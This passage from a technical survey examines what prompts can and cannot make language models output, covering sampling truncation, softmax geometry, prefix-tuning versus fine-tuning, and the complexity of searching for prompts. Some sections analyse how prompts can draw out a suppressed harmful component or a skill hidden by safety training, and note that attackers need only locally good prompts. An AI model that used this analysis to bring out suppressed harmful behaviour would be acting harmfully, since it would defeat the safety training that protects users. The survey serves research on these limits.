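| Top-k with k = 2 | tea 62.5%, coffee 37.5% | ink 96%, tea 4% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | tea 53%, coffee 32%, juice 15% | ink 100% |
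| Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 | All four, unchanged | ink 100% |

Top-k and top-p make "ink" impossible after the first prompt, but all three rules keep it after the second. So a token that truncation rules out in one context can still be possible in another. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) describe the result of truncation as a tree of possible texts with some branches cut off. They note that models are often overconfident after post-training, so truncation leaves only a few tokens at each step.

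Temperature alone removes no tokens, but it can change which tokens a truncation rule removes. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that top-p and min-p can keep different tokens depending on whether the system applies temperature before or after the cut. In the cup example, top-p keeps three tokens if it cuts first. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, the probabilities flatten to 38%, 29%, 20% and 13%, and top-p keeps all four. A temperature of 0.5 applied first would leave only "tea" and "coffee". Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

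### Impossible in one context, possible in another

A truncated sampler can produce a string only if truncation keeps every token in it. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often human-written text fails this test. They ran passages from books, news reports and Wikipedia through five open models and checked whether truncation would keep each token, given the text before it.

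Truncation with k = 10 excluded about 18% of the tokens the writers had chosen. With k = 50 or p = 0.9, it excluded about 8%, and with p = 0.95 about 4%. The writer's token usually ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but some tokens ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155.

If each of 50 tokens had an independent 8% chance of exclusion, the sampler could produce only about 1.5% of such passages word for word. The true share may differ because exclusions can depend on one another, as Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, but the sampler probably still can't generate most of these passages from their own opening words.

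But another prompt could quote the passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the model copies reliably, each token in turn becomes the most probable one, so none of the rules removes it. The sampler removes tokens only from the model's output, so a user can still type text that the system would not generate on its own.

### Which results survive truncation?

The claim that every string is possible after every prompt is false under truncation.

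Proofs about greedy outputs still hold under truncated sampling. Truncation always keeps the most probable token, and rescaling can only raise its probability. So if a prompt makes a string the greedy output, that string is at least as probable under truncated sampling as under ordinary sampling. The same is true of any string with a probability above one half, because such a string is always the greedy output.

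The prompt also still reweights the components in Wolf and colleagues' theorem under truncation, because it changes the model's whole distribution before the sampler cuts it. Suppose the ill-behaved component P₋ starts every sentence with "Idiot", while the well-behaved component P₊ does so 0.7% of the time and otherwise starts with "Thanks". Each prompt sentence that starts with "Idiot" then adds 5 to the log-odds of P₋, if the components otherwise agree. The table starts from log-odds of -20, as in the earlier example.

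| "Idiot" sentences in the prompt | Weight of P₋ | Chance of another, no truncation | Chance of another, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 99.3% | 100% |

Under truncated sampling, the behavior does not appear until the prompt is almost long enough to make it dominant, and then it becomes certain. For example, a million responses to a three-sentence prompt would contain no insults, though adding one more sentence to the prompt would produce them half the time. A rate of zero under truncated sampling is therefore not evidence that the model has no ill-behaved component.

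Wolf and colleagues remark that the prompts from their theorem also work under greedy decoding and top-p sampling, because the entire model converges to P₋. Convergence makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose P₋ produces insults 90% of the time, with a thousand equally likely opening words, and otherwise produces one polite sentence that starts with "Thanks". Its average behavior score is -0.8. But "Thanks" has a probability of 10% and each insulting opening only 0.09%, so greedy decoding always produces the polite sentence. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 hardly changes the average if it restricts only the choice of opening word. The remark is most secure when P₋ never produces a good sentence.

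The table shows the effect on the other main results as well.

| Result | Effect of truncated sampling |
|---|---|
| Suppressed behaviors (Wolf and colleagues) | Reweighting continues, but the average score may differ |
| Harm above a small threshold (Su and colleagues) | Can fail, since a cut can reduce a 1% chance of harm to zero |
| Control theory (Bhargava and colleagues) and Turing completeness (Qiu and colleagues) | None on the greedy output |
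| Sampled reachable sets (Cheng and colleagues) | Estimates hold only for the sampler used in the experiment |
| Universal approximation (Hsu and Lai) | None, since the output is a number and not a sampled token |
| Limits from counting (Yu and colleagues) | None |
| Limits from dilution (Yu and colleagues) | Apply to the full distribution, and a cut can magnify small differences |

The last row applies to the earlier case in which dilution leaves "yes" slightly more probable than "no" after one query and slightly less probable after another. Top-p with p = 0.5 keeps only "yes" after the first query and only "no" after the second. With p = 0.9, it keeps both tokens after each query, so the answers remain close to random.

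### Rounding to zero

Even without a truncation rule, a computer can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Software usually computes softmax by subtracting the top score from every score and then taking exponentials. The top token gets exp(0) = 1, and a token whose score is lower by x gets exp(−x).

In the 16-bit format float16, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. If a token scores x below the top token, softmax computes e⁻ˣ for it, which rounds to zero once x exceeds about 17.3, so a token that scores 18 below the top one gets probability zero. The limit is about 104 in the standard 32-bit format, or about 87 on systems that treat that format's very smallest numbers as zero. It is about 93 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than float16.

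This kind of rounding, called underflow, matters little in 32-bit arithmetic, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵ would not appear in any realistic number of draws. In float16, probabilities below about one in 34 million round to zero, and a busy service could draw that many tokens. As with truncation, whether a token is lost depends on the context, because a prompt that narrows the gap in scores enough makes the token possible again. Software can calculate log-probabilities directly from the scores, so it may report a finite log-probability for a token that the sampler can never draw.

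Rounding can also create ties between tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.01% and 49.99%, their scores differ by 0.0004. For scores between 16 and 32, neighboring numbers are about 0.016 apart in float16 and 0.125 apart in bfloat16, so either format usually erases the difference. The smallest nonzero difference in bfloat16 in this range gives probabilities of about 53% and 47%. A proof that relies on tiny differences between the top two tokens may therefore fail on real hardware. Constructions like Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer, which needs high precision in its attention scores, may also fail.

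Longer outputs are harder to reach. Meyer and colleagues group the vectors inside a transformer into regions by the next token they make most probable, then by the next two tokens, and so on. These regions shrink exponentially as the string gets longer, so beyond some length a transformer can no longer reach them.

### The geometry of the output layer

A language model condenses the text into a final vector h with d entries, then scores each token v by the dot product h·wᵥ, where wᵥ is a fixed vector for that token. A prompt can change h but not the token vectors.

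The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. In the largest models that Godey and Artzi (2026) trained for *Lost in Backpropagation*, the 4,096 entries of h determine the scores of 49,152 tokens. Softmax then subtracts the same amount from every score in a context to get the log-probabilities. A table of these log-probabilities, with one row per context, has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) at most d + 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the model's probabilities must be wrong for at least one context.

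The smallest case has d = 1 and three tokens, A, B and C, whose vectors are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h, so for every h

P(B)² = P(A) × P(C)

No prompt, not even a soft prompt, can therefore give the tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, since 0.2² is 0.04 and 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that freely chosen inputs can produce any final vector h, but no value of h gives these probabilities.

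A list of V next-token probabilities has V − 1 degrees of freedom, but the prompt controls at most d, so there are nearly no complete lists that a prompt can produce exactly. The limit is much weaker for the most likely tokens, which matter most in practice.

Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable token vectors, an h with only two entries can rank the right token first in every context and match its probability as closely as desired. For example, the token vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle. The token that h points at then ranks first, and a longer h gives it a higher probability. This arrangement is impractical because neighboring tokens are so close together that h would have to be extremely long to separate them. With 49,152 tokens and vectors of length 1, h would need a length of more than a billion to give a token a score 10 points higher than its neighbors.

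Flatter distributions need more entries in h. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) considers targets that split the probability equally among k tokens. With ideal token vectors and an ideal h, a model can represent every such target if h has at least 2k entries, so 4,096 entries are enough for any set of up to 2,048 tokens. A user who prompts such a model for a uniformly random choice from 3,000 tokens may therefore be asking for a distribution it cannot produce, depending on which tokens are on the list. Real models need more entries than this because their final vectors are imperfect.

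The rank limit seems to have little effect on ordinary text. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even random token vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The limit matters even less under truncated sampling, which uses only the top tokens.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models with the next-token frequencies in their training data. An approximation limited only by rank came much closer to these frequencies than even the largest models did, so rank explains little of the models' error. It is still unknown whether this would hold for a much larger sample of contexts.

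### Tokens that can never rank first

In the three-token example, B's score is always between those of A and C. No prompt raises B's probability above one third, which it reaches only when all three scores are equal.

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves in general that if a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the token vectors, some other token always scores at least as high. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors. A vector inside it is a weighted average of the vectors at its corners, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

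Greedy decoding will essentially never produce such a token. Ordinary sampling can, and so can top-p sampling if it keeps the token. But the token's probability is at most one half after any prompt, so a string with 20 such tokens has a probability of at most about one in a million. This limit is stronger than truncation because no prompt can remove it.

Demeter and colleagues used an approximate method to look for these tokens in small recurrent networks. In one design, they classified 6,155 words as interior with 50-entry vectors and 2,064 with 200-entry vectors. They then compared the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text. In the 200-entry model, the 500 highest peaks in each group averaged 0.1% for interior words and 99% for other words.

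Larger models rarely have this problem. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test for whether a token can ever rank first. A token ranks first when h satisfies one linear inequality for each competing token, and a standard optimization method can determine whether any h satisfies them all. They found that every token could rank first in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not, mostly rare fragments and noise.

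Only two of the affected tokens were word stems. One was "erecti", which came from unusual splits of rare or misspelled medical words. A model that can't rank this token first can often spell the word with other tokens, so a word can still be reachable when one of its tokens is not.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no affected tokens. None of these counts covers recent chat models. But Grivas and colleagues expect no affected tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 with random vectors once the vectors have more than about 30 entries, and the vectors in modern models have thousands.

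This suggests that geometry is not the main reason Bhargava and colleagues' search missed more than half of the randomly chosen tokens in Falcon-7b, although Grivas and colleagues did not test that model. Their test also shows only that some vector h would put a token first, not that any prompt produces that vector.

A trained model may fail to produce a token even when the geometry allows it. Some vocabularies contain tokens that almost never occurred in the training text, for example because the developers built the tokenizer from different data. When asked to repeat such an under-trained token, models have sometimes produced an unrelated word, even though the prompt quoted the token.

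Repeating tokens can be hard to learn, even though suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 576 entries in h on sequences that each repeated a single token, and learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 tokens, training did not properly converge at any learning rate they tried, though each token occurred about 300 times on average. They attribute this to the output layer, which removed 95 to 99% of the training signal (measured by its length as a vector) in the language models they examined.

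## Can a prompt do everything that fine-tuning can?

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, which changes its weights. A prompt changes only the model's input. Prompting can't replace fine-tuning for some models, such as one whose output doesn't depend on the prompt. Most trained models do respond to prompts, so for them it matters which changes a prompt can produce and which require new weights.

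Two theories address this question, one based on how attention works and the other on treating a prompt as evidence about the task. Both give clear limits on what prompts can do in small or idealized models, but neither proves that large language models have the same limits. In experiments, prompts have sometimes done worse than fine-tuning and sometimes much better.

### Why a prefix can't redirect a single attention layer

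Before their universality proof for prefixes, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit on what prefixes can do. Let eᵢⱼ be the exponential of the attention score that token i gives to token j. Without a prefix, the share of token i's attention that goes to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / Σᵣ eᵢᵣ

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the text. A prefix of one vector adds one term to the sum and leaves every numerator as it was. If the prefix takes a share pᵢ of token i's attention, the new share of token j is

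A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − pᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

A prefix takes the same fraction of attention from every token in the text, so the ratios between the tokens' shares stay the same. Suppose three tokens have weights of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. A prefix vector with a weight of 10 takes half and leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. In the paper's example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some text, no prefix can make it attend more to another word in that text.

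If tᵢ is the layer's output for token i without a prefix and v is the value of the prefix vector, the formula behind the Self-Attention Control Theorem gives a new output of

t′ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) tᵢ + pᵢ v

The vector v is the same for every text, and the text determines only how far the output moves toward it. A prefix of n vectors provides n directions, and the text can affect how they combine. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, they found that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so the text had little effect on how the directions combined.

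Fine-tuning has no such restriction. It can change the query and key matrices, which adds a different amount to each score. The weights of 6, 3 and 1 could become 1, 3 and 6.

### What a prefix could teach small transformers

Petrov and colleagues tested whether this limit matters in practice. They trained small transformers on simple tasks with lists of numbers, then tried to teach the models other tasks, either with a prefix or by changing the weights.

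The first model had one layer and one attention head, and learned to sort ten digits in ascending order. To write the first digit of its answer, it attended most to the smallest digits. Sorting in descending order requires attending most to the largest. Full fine-tuning reversed the attention pattern and the model learned the new task, but a one-vector prefix failed completely.

A second model was trained equally on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two to every number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model performed one more or less at random. A prefix could make it do any one of the four reliably. The authors suggest that the layer works on all the tasks at once and that the prefix pushes its output toward one of the solutions.

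Petrov and colleagues then gave a deeper model two tasks it had not seen in training. One was to sort a list of numbers and add one to each, which combines two tasks it had seen. The other was to replace each number with the number of times it occurs in the list.

| New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order, after training only on ascending order | 0% | 85% |
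| One of four tasks from training | 90% to 98% | High (no figure given) |
| Sort and add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Count occurrences | 0% to 1% | 92% |

The 92% comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable change to some of the weight matrices. This version had exactly as many adjustable numbers as a prefix of 12 vectors that scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail merely because it had too few.

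The LoRA result also complicates the explanation based on attention. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, so the model learned to count without any change to the query and key matrices it uses to compute attention. This presumably worked because the altered layers passed different vectors to later attention layers. A prefix can also change the vectors that later layers receive, so its failure on this task needs a further explanation.

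### Does the limit hold in deeper models?

The derivation covers one layer, and a prefix can change relative attention from the second layer on. Suppose every token gives the prefix a share p of its attention in the first layer. The second layer then receives (1 − p)t + pv for each token instead of t. If H combines the second layer's query and key matrices, the score between tokens i and j becomes

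(1 − p)² tᵢ·Htⱼ + p(1 − p) v·Htⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

Softmax cancels the terms that are the same for every j. The first term is the original score scaled down, and the second raises or lowers token j's score. For example, let p be 0.5, and let the original scores of tokens A and B be 2 and 1, so A gets 2.7 times as much attention as B. If v·Ht is 0 for A and 4 for B, the new scores are 0.5 and 1.25, and B gets 2.1 times as much attention as A.

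In this simplified case, the prefix makes B more attractive to every token, whereas fine-tuning could make B more attractive to one token and less attractive to another. If tokens give the prefix different shares of their attention, the prefix can have some effect on particular pairs, but only through those shares. Petrov and colleagues argue from a similar calculation that prefixes remain less expressive than fine-tuning in deep models, but leave a formal analysis to future work.

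Their later universality proof shows that no general rule prevents a prefix from making a model perform new tasks. When the input is a single query vector, there are no other input tokens whose relative attention matters, and a long prefix supplies as many directions as the function needs. For longer inputs, the proof uses more layers. Even the earlier paper describes a transformer in which one soft vector can specify any mapping from a one-token query to a one-token answer. The vector serves as a lookup table, and the network only reads the entry for the query.

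Both constructions use weights chosen for the purpose. With some other weights, no prefix works. For instance, if a feed-forward layer multiplies everything by zero, it erases the input and no prefix can restore it. Training is unlikely to produce that layer, but nobody has shown that it produces weights like those in the proofs either. Petrov and colleagues also seem to have become more cautious in their claims. In an early version of their abstract, they wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn tasks that require new attention patterns. In the published version, as Genewein and colleagues quote it, they wrote "may not be able to".

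Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked for changes in how the text's own tokens attend to each other when a trained prefix is added, using two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took the attention weights in the last layer, removed the part that went to the prefix and rescaled the rest. The remaining pattern had changed considerably, which could not happen under the one-layer formula. However, they show this for only one example from each of two data sets.

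They also compared the internal vectors of the 3-billion-parameter model with and without tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical vectors. The similarity was 0.998 after LoRA, 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors and 0.80 with a prefix of 64. These results are weaker evidence about attention than Wang and colleagues suggest, because a prefix moves the layer's output toward v even when relative attention stays the same.

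Prefixes still performed badly in these models. Wang and colleagues gave each method one training example per category and averaged the accuracy over five runs. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B chat.

| Task | Categories | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a comment | 28 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% |
| Topic of an encyclopedia abstract | 14 | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
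| Questions about dates | 6 | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% |

Wang and colleagues blame attention dilution between the prefix and the input. But two of the prefix scores, 3.6% and 16.7%, are close to what random guessing would give. They suggest that training failed to find a good prefix, and are not evidence that none exists.

### The Bayesian limit

The other theory doesn't depend on the network's design. Genewein and colleagues argue that a well-trained model is a Bayesian mixture of its training tasks. If so, a prompt can only change each task's weight in the mixture, and only according to Bayes' rule.

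A prompt therefore can't add a task that had no weight in training if the task requires behavior unlike that of any task that did. It also may not be able to produce a chosen combination of task weights, even if every task involved was common in training.

Coin flips illustrate the second problem. Suppose a model is trained on sequences of flips, where each sequence comes from a single coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The new task uses only two coins, with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and each sequence comes from one of them, picked at random. The best predictor for this task starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5, then moves quickly toward 0.2 or 0.8 as it observes more flips.

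After a prompt with a heads and b tails, the trained predictor gives a coin with bias θ a weight proportional to θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ. This weight has a single peak, at θ = a/(a + b), which narrows with more flips. The new task requires two separate peaks with no weight between them, and no choice of a and b produces that. The table shows each predictor's chance of heads after a run of heads.

| Heads seen so far | Best predictor for the two coins | Trained predictor, no prompt | Trained predictor, prompted with three heads and three tails |
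|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The balanced prompt makes the predictor more confident that the coin is fair, so it learns too slowly. Without a prompt, it learns fast enough at first, but its estimate can go past 0.8.

The extra loss is modest in this case. Over 50 flips, the trained predictor's expected log loss without a prompt is about 1.5 higher than that of a predictor given the coin's bias. For the best two-coin predictor, the difference is about 0.7. The trained predictor can adapt to either coin, but it needs more flips than the two-coin predictor.

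### How soft prompts and weight tuning compared

Genewein and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. They trained both on flips of random coins, then tuned them for a new task on sequences of 50 flips, using four kinds of prompt and several ways of changing the weights.

For the single coin with a bias of 0.2, a six-vector soft prompt made both networks predict as well as possible. On the two-coin task, soft prompts helped more than any other kind of prompt, but no prompt reached the best possible performance, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer, and the tuned networks still predicted well on sequences of 200 flips.

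The Bayesian argument covers only hard prompts, because a soft vector is not a coin flip and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the network should respond to it. The failure of soft prompts on the two-coin task is therefore an experimental finding that may not hold for other networks. Soft prompts did come close to the best two-coin performance in an untrained transformer with random weights, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips. LoRA was very effective on the same network.

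The limit for hard prompts also has exceptions. If the training data had come from two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins with equal weight. With broader training, a prompt containing many separate sequences, some mostly heads and others mostly tails, could lead the predictor to treat every new sequence as coming from one of two coins.

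Genewein and colleagues show that this approach works for the Solomonoff mixture, an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. A suitable prompt can bring it as close as desired to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long. It is an open problem whether a short prompt would be enough.

Language models are closer to the broadly trained predictor than to the coin predictor. A user can tell a language model that there are two coins and give their biases. The coin example proves that prompting can fail even when training covered every part of a task, but it doesn't show that language models often fail this way.

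### An argument that examples can replace fine-tuning

Sharma (2025), *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its main theorem states that a base model can match the fine-tuned model's output distribution as closely as desired if its prompt contains enough examples from the fine-tuning data. The theorem assumes unlimited context and computation, access to the fine-tuning data, and the Turing-completeness of transformers.

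The proof has three steps. The fine-tuned model computes a computable function. The base model can simulate any Turing machine, so it can compute that function too. A prompt that lists input-output pairs then gets the base model to compute it.

The second step is a mistake because proofs of Turing-completeness show that suitable weights exist, not that a particular base model has them. A transformer whose weights are all zero has the same architecture but can compute almost nothing.

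The third step has a separate problem, because a list of examples is not a program. Even a model that can run any program may not infer the right function from examples. Sharma relies on the theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, but that theory requires the task to be among those the model learned in training. Genewein and colleagues identify the same condition as a limit on prompting.

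More specific theorems in the paper give the number of examples needed. They include an error term η for how imperfectly the base model learns from its prompt, and the paper assumes that η is small. If η is large, the prompted model can be far from the fine-tuned one no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Assuming a small η means assuming that in-context learning works well, which is most of what needed to be proved.

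The number of samples required is also impractical for text generation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 100 different contexts and an error of 0.1, Sharma's estimate is 4.6 billion samples. At two or more tokens each, they would fill over 9,000 context windows of a million tokens. The paper's derivation gives a larger figure, which grows with the square of the vocabulary size, but a standard argument supports the smaller one. The samples must also come from the fine-tuned model's own distribution, so someone would have to fine-tune the model first.

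For a limited context window, Sharma proposes choosing different examples for each query, such as those most similar to it. About 500 examples would then be enough for a simple classification task, again apart from η. This is an easier goal than finding one prompt that works for every query. Sharma reports no experiments and leaves tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

A weaker version of the theorem is sound, since a model that can reliably run any program could run the fine-tuned model if the prompt contained it as a program. But that prompt would need to contain billions of numbers.

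### Measured comparisons

Fine-tuning can be bad at teaching facts. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts are more useful in a prompt than in fine-tuning data. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts or put the facts in its prompt, then measured which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability.

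One data set had 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test for these celebrities was to pick the right name from four, given the description. The model was almost always right with the whole data set in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is much worse than guessing. It kept choosing names that had come after a description in the training data.

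Prompting was also better in most of the other tests. Its advantage was large when the model had to draw conclusions from pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and smaller for reversed comparisons between made-up things. Another data set contained 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories. There, prompting had an advantage on reversals and deductions, but hardly any when the articles gave only one fact about a category and the model had to work out the rest.

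Ordinary fine-tuning failed to draw the missing conclusions, but it could store them in the weights once they were written out. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the data in its prompt and write down what followed from it, then added these statements to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and often better on the hierarchy.

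Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on patterns instead of facts in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They invented simple languages whose grammar generates strings of symbols, and gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters up to 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as training data. To pass, a model had to give new valid strings a higher probability than strings that broke the rules, some by only a small edit.

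Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, although in a few models the difference was small. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if that language was close to the original. Fine-tuning gave similar results in all the models, while the results of in-context learning varied widely, improved with model size, and depended on which tokens served as the language's symbols.

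Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on MNLI, an English data set about whether one sentence follows from another, where fine-tuning generalized better to unfamiliar data. Across these papers, prompting generalized better than, as well as or worse than fine-tuning, depending on the task. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some earlier disagreements arose because researchers gave one method more data, a larger model or better settings. Their comparison uses the same examples for both methods and the best settings for each.

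More examples in the prompt don't always help. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400, partly because the model made more formatting errors. On two other sets of questions, the difference was less than one percentage point. The paper suggests that many examples are more useful for adapting a model to a specific task than for general tasks that its training already covered well.

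None of these experiments used today's leading models. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, in-context learning improved with model size while fine-tuning did not, so prompting may now compare better with fine-tuning than it did in these experiments.

### Selecting, combining and learning skills

Prompting is easiest when the model already has the required skill and the prompt only has to trigger it. Both theories predict that a prompt will succeed in this case, and the four-task experiment confirmed it. Fine-tuning isn't necessary here, though it may still be more convenient.

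Combining skills is less predictable. The Bayesian guarantee didn't cover the prefix that made a model sort numbers and add one, because that task was absent from training. The attention theory doesn't predict which combinations will work either. It only suggests that a combination is more likely to work if the model already has the attention patterns it requires.

The hardest case is a skill that is entirely new to the model, as counting was for the small transformer. In a large model, it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming expressions, similar to taking derivatives in calculus, and tested Gemini on combinations of rules that it had not seen together. Prompting did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. The procedure was new, but Gemini already knew calculus and could follow rules, so it may have been combining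 existing skills.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to learn from examples in later prompts. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model that received further training to make better predictions from examples in its prompt. Going from 8 to 512 examples raised its accuracy by over 15%, compared with about 4.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can't create new skills, a prompt that gets a model to behave harmfully must be using a skill that safety training hid but did not remove. This is plausible when a short prompt produces detailed harmful content. It is less certain in general, because a long prompt can supply the content itself and because Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this limit on prompts holds in large models.

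## If a suitable prompt exists, can it be found?

Most of the theorems so far establish whether a suitable prompt exists, but not how much work it would take to find one. Suppose a model writes an insult if its prompt contains one particular string of 128 random bits, and never otherwise. The string fits in 32 typed characters, so a short prompt reaches the behavior. But there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, and trying them one by one would take about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, or 1.7 × 10³⁸. At a trillion tries per second, that is about five billion billion years.

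Suppose instead that each correct bit makes the insult slightly more probable, and that the searcher can measure this probability. The searcher can then start with any string, flip one bit at a time, and keep each flip that raises the probability, which takes at most 129 measurements. The two behaviors are equally reachable, but only in the second case can the searcher tell whether a change to a wrong string has brought it closer to the right one.

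How long a search takes also depends on how many prompts work. If a fraction f of the candidates succeed, random guessing takes about 1/f tries on average.

### Deciding whether a prompt exists

Yu and colleagues analyze how hard it is to search for text prompts in general. They ask whether any prompt within a given length limit lets a given transformer meet a target average loss on a list of query-answer pairs. The limit is polynomial in the length of the longest answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete.

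NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. The prompt problem is in NP because a computer can check a prompt by running the model and computing the loss. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, since a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. The result holds even for a single query-answer pair, and also when greedy decoding must produce the right answers. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

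The proof translates an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. A 3-SAT problem has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three conditions, at least one of which must hold. For example, the clauses might be "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or not c". Setting a to true and b and c to false satisfies both clauses.

For each 3-SAT problem, Yu and colleagues design a transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. A prompt sets a variable to true by repeating its token often enough, and to false by leaving it out. In the example, the prompt "a a a a a a" makes only a true. (The proof assumes at least six variables and six clauses.) The network's single working attention layer computes each token's share of the text by averaging over it.

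The query is the token for the first clause, and the correct answer lists the tokens for the remaining clauses in order. At each step, the network gives the correct next token a high score only if the current clause holds. The loss target is log 2, so the whole answer, and therefore each of its tokens, must have a probability of at least one half. A prompt can meet this target only if it satisfies every clause. Conversely, every solution of the 3-SAT problem gives a prompt that meets the target, except solutions that make all the variables true or all of them false, which are easy to check separately. An efficient method for finding prompts for every transformer would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently.

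### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The proof uses a transformer built specially for each 3-SAT problem, and nothing suggests that training produces networks like these. 3-SAT is itself NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial problems with very large numbers of variables. Finding a prompt could likewise be easy for every model trained so far.

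Yu and colleagues note that their results on optimal prompts don't extend to methods that find only a local optimum, such as most gradient-based methods. A developer can't rely on these results for protection, because an attacker rarely needs the best possible prompt and the results don't establish that any particular deployed model is hard to search.

The difficulty also depends on how the length limit is written. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer that answers yes or no accepts any text up to a given length. The problem is NP-hard if the limit is written in unary, as a row of n marks, and NEXPTIME-hard if it is written in binary. A NEXPTIME-hard problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The binary version is harder only because a short binary number can stand for an enormous length. For example, 67 binary digits are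 enough to write a limit of 10²⁰ tokens, which is far beyond any context window.

### Does a prompt found on examples work on new queries?

A search usually tests prompts on a limited number of examples, so if it tries enough prompts, some will fit by luck. For example, a prompt that produces random answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten of ten yes-or-no questions right, so a search over a few thousand such prompts will probably find one that does.

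Yu and colleagues bound this effect. They count a query as solved if its loss is below a chosen threshold, and compare the share of solved queries among N random examples with the share in the whole distribution that the examples come from. With a vocabulary of T tokens, the two shares differ by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, keeping the difference below 10 percentage points takes about 100,000 examples. This is more than necessary. A standard argument that simply counts the possible prompts brings the number down to about 6,000.

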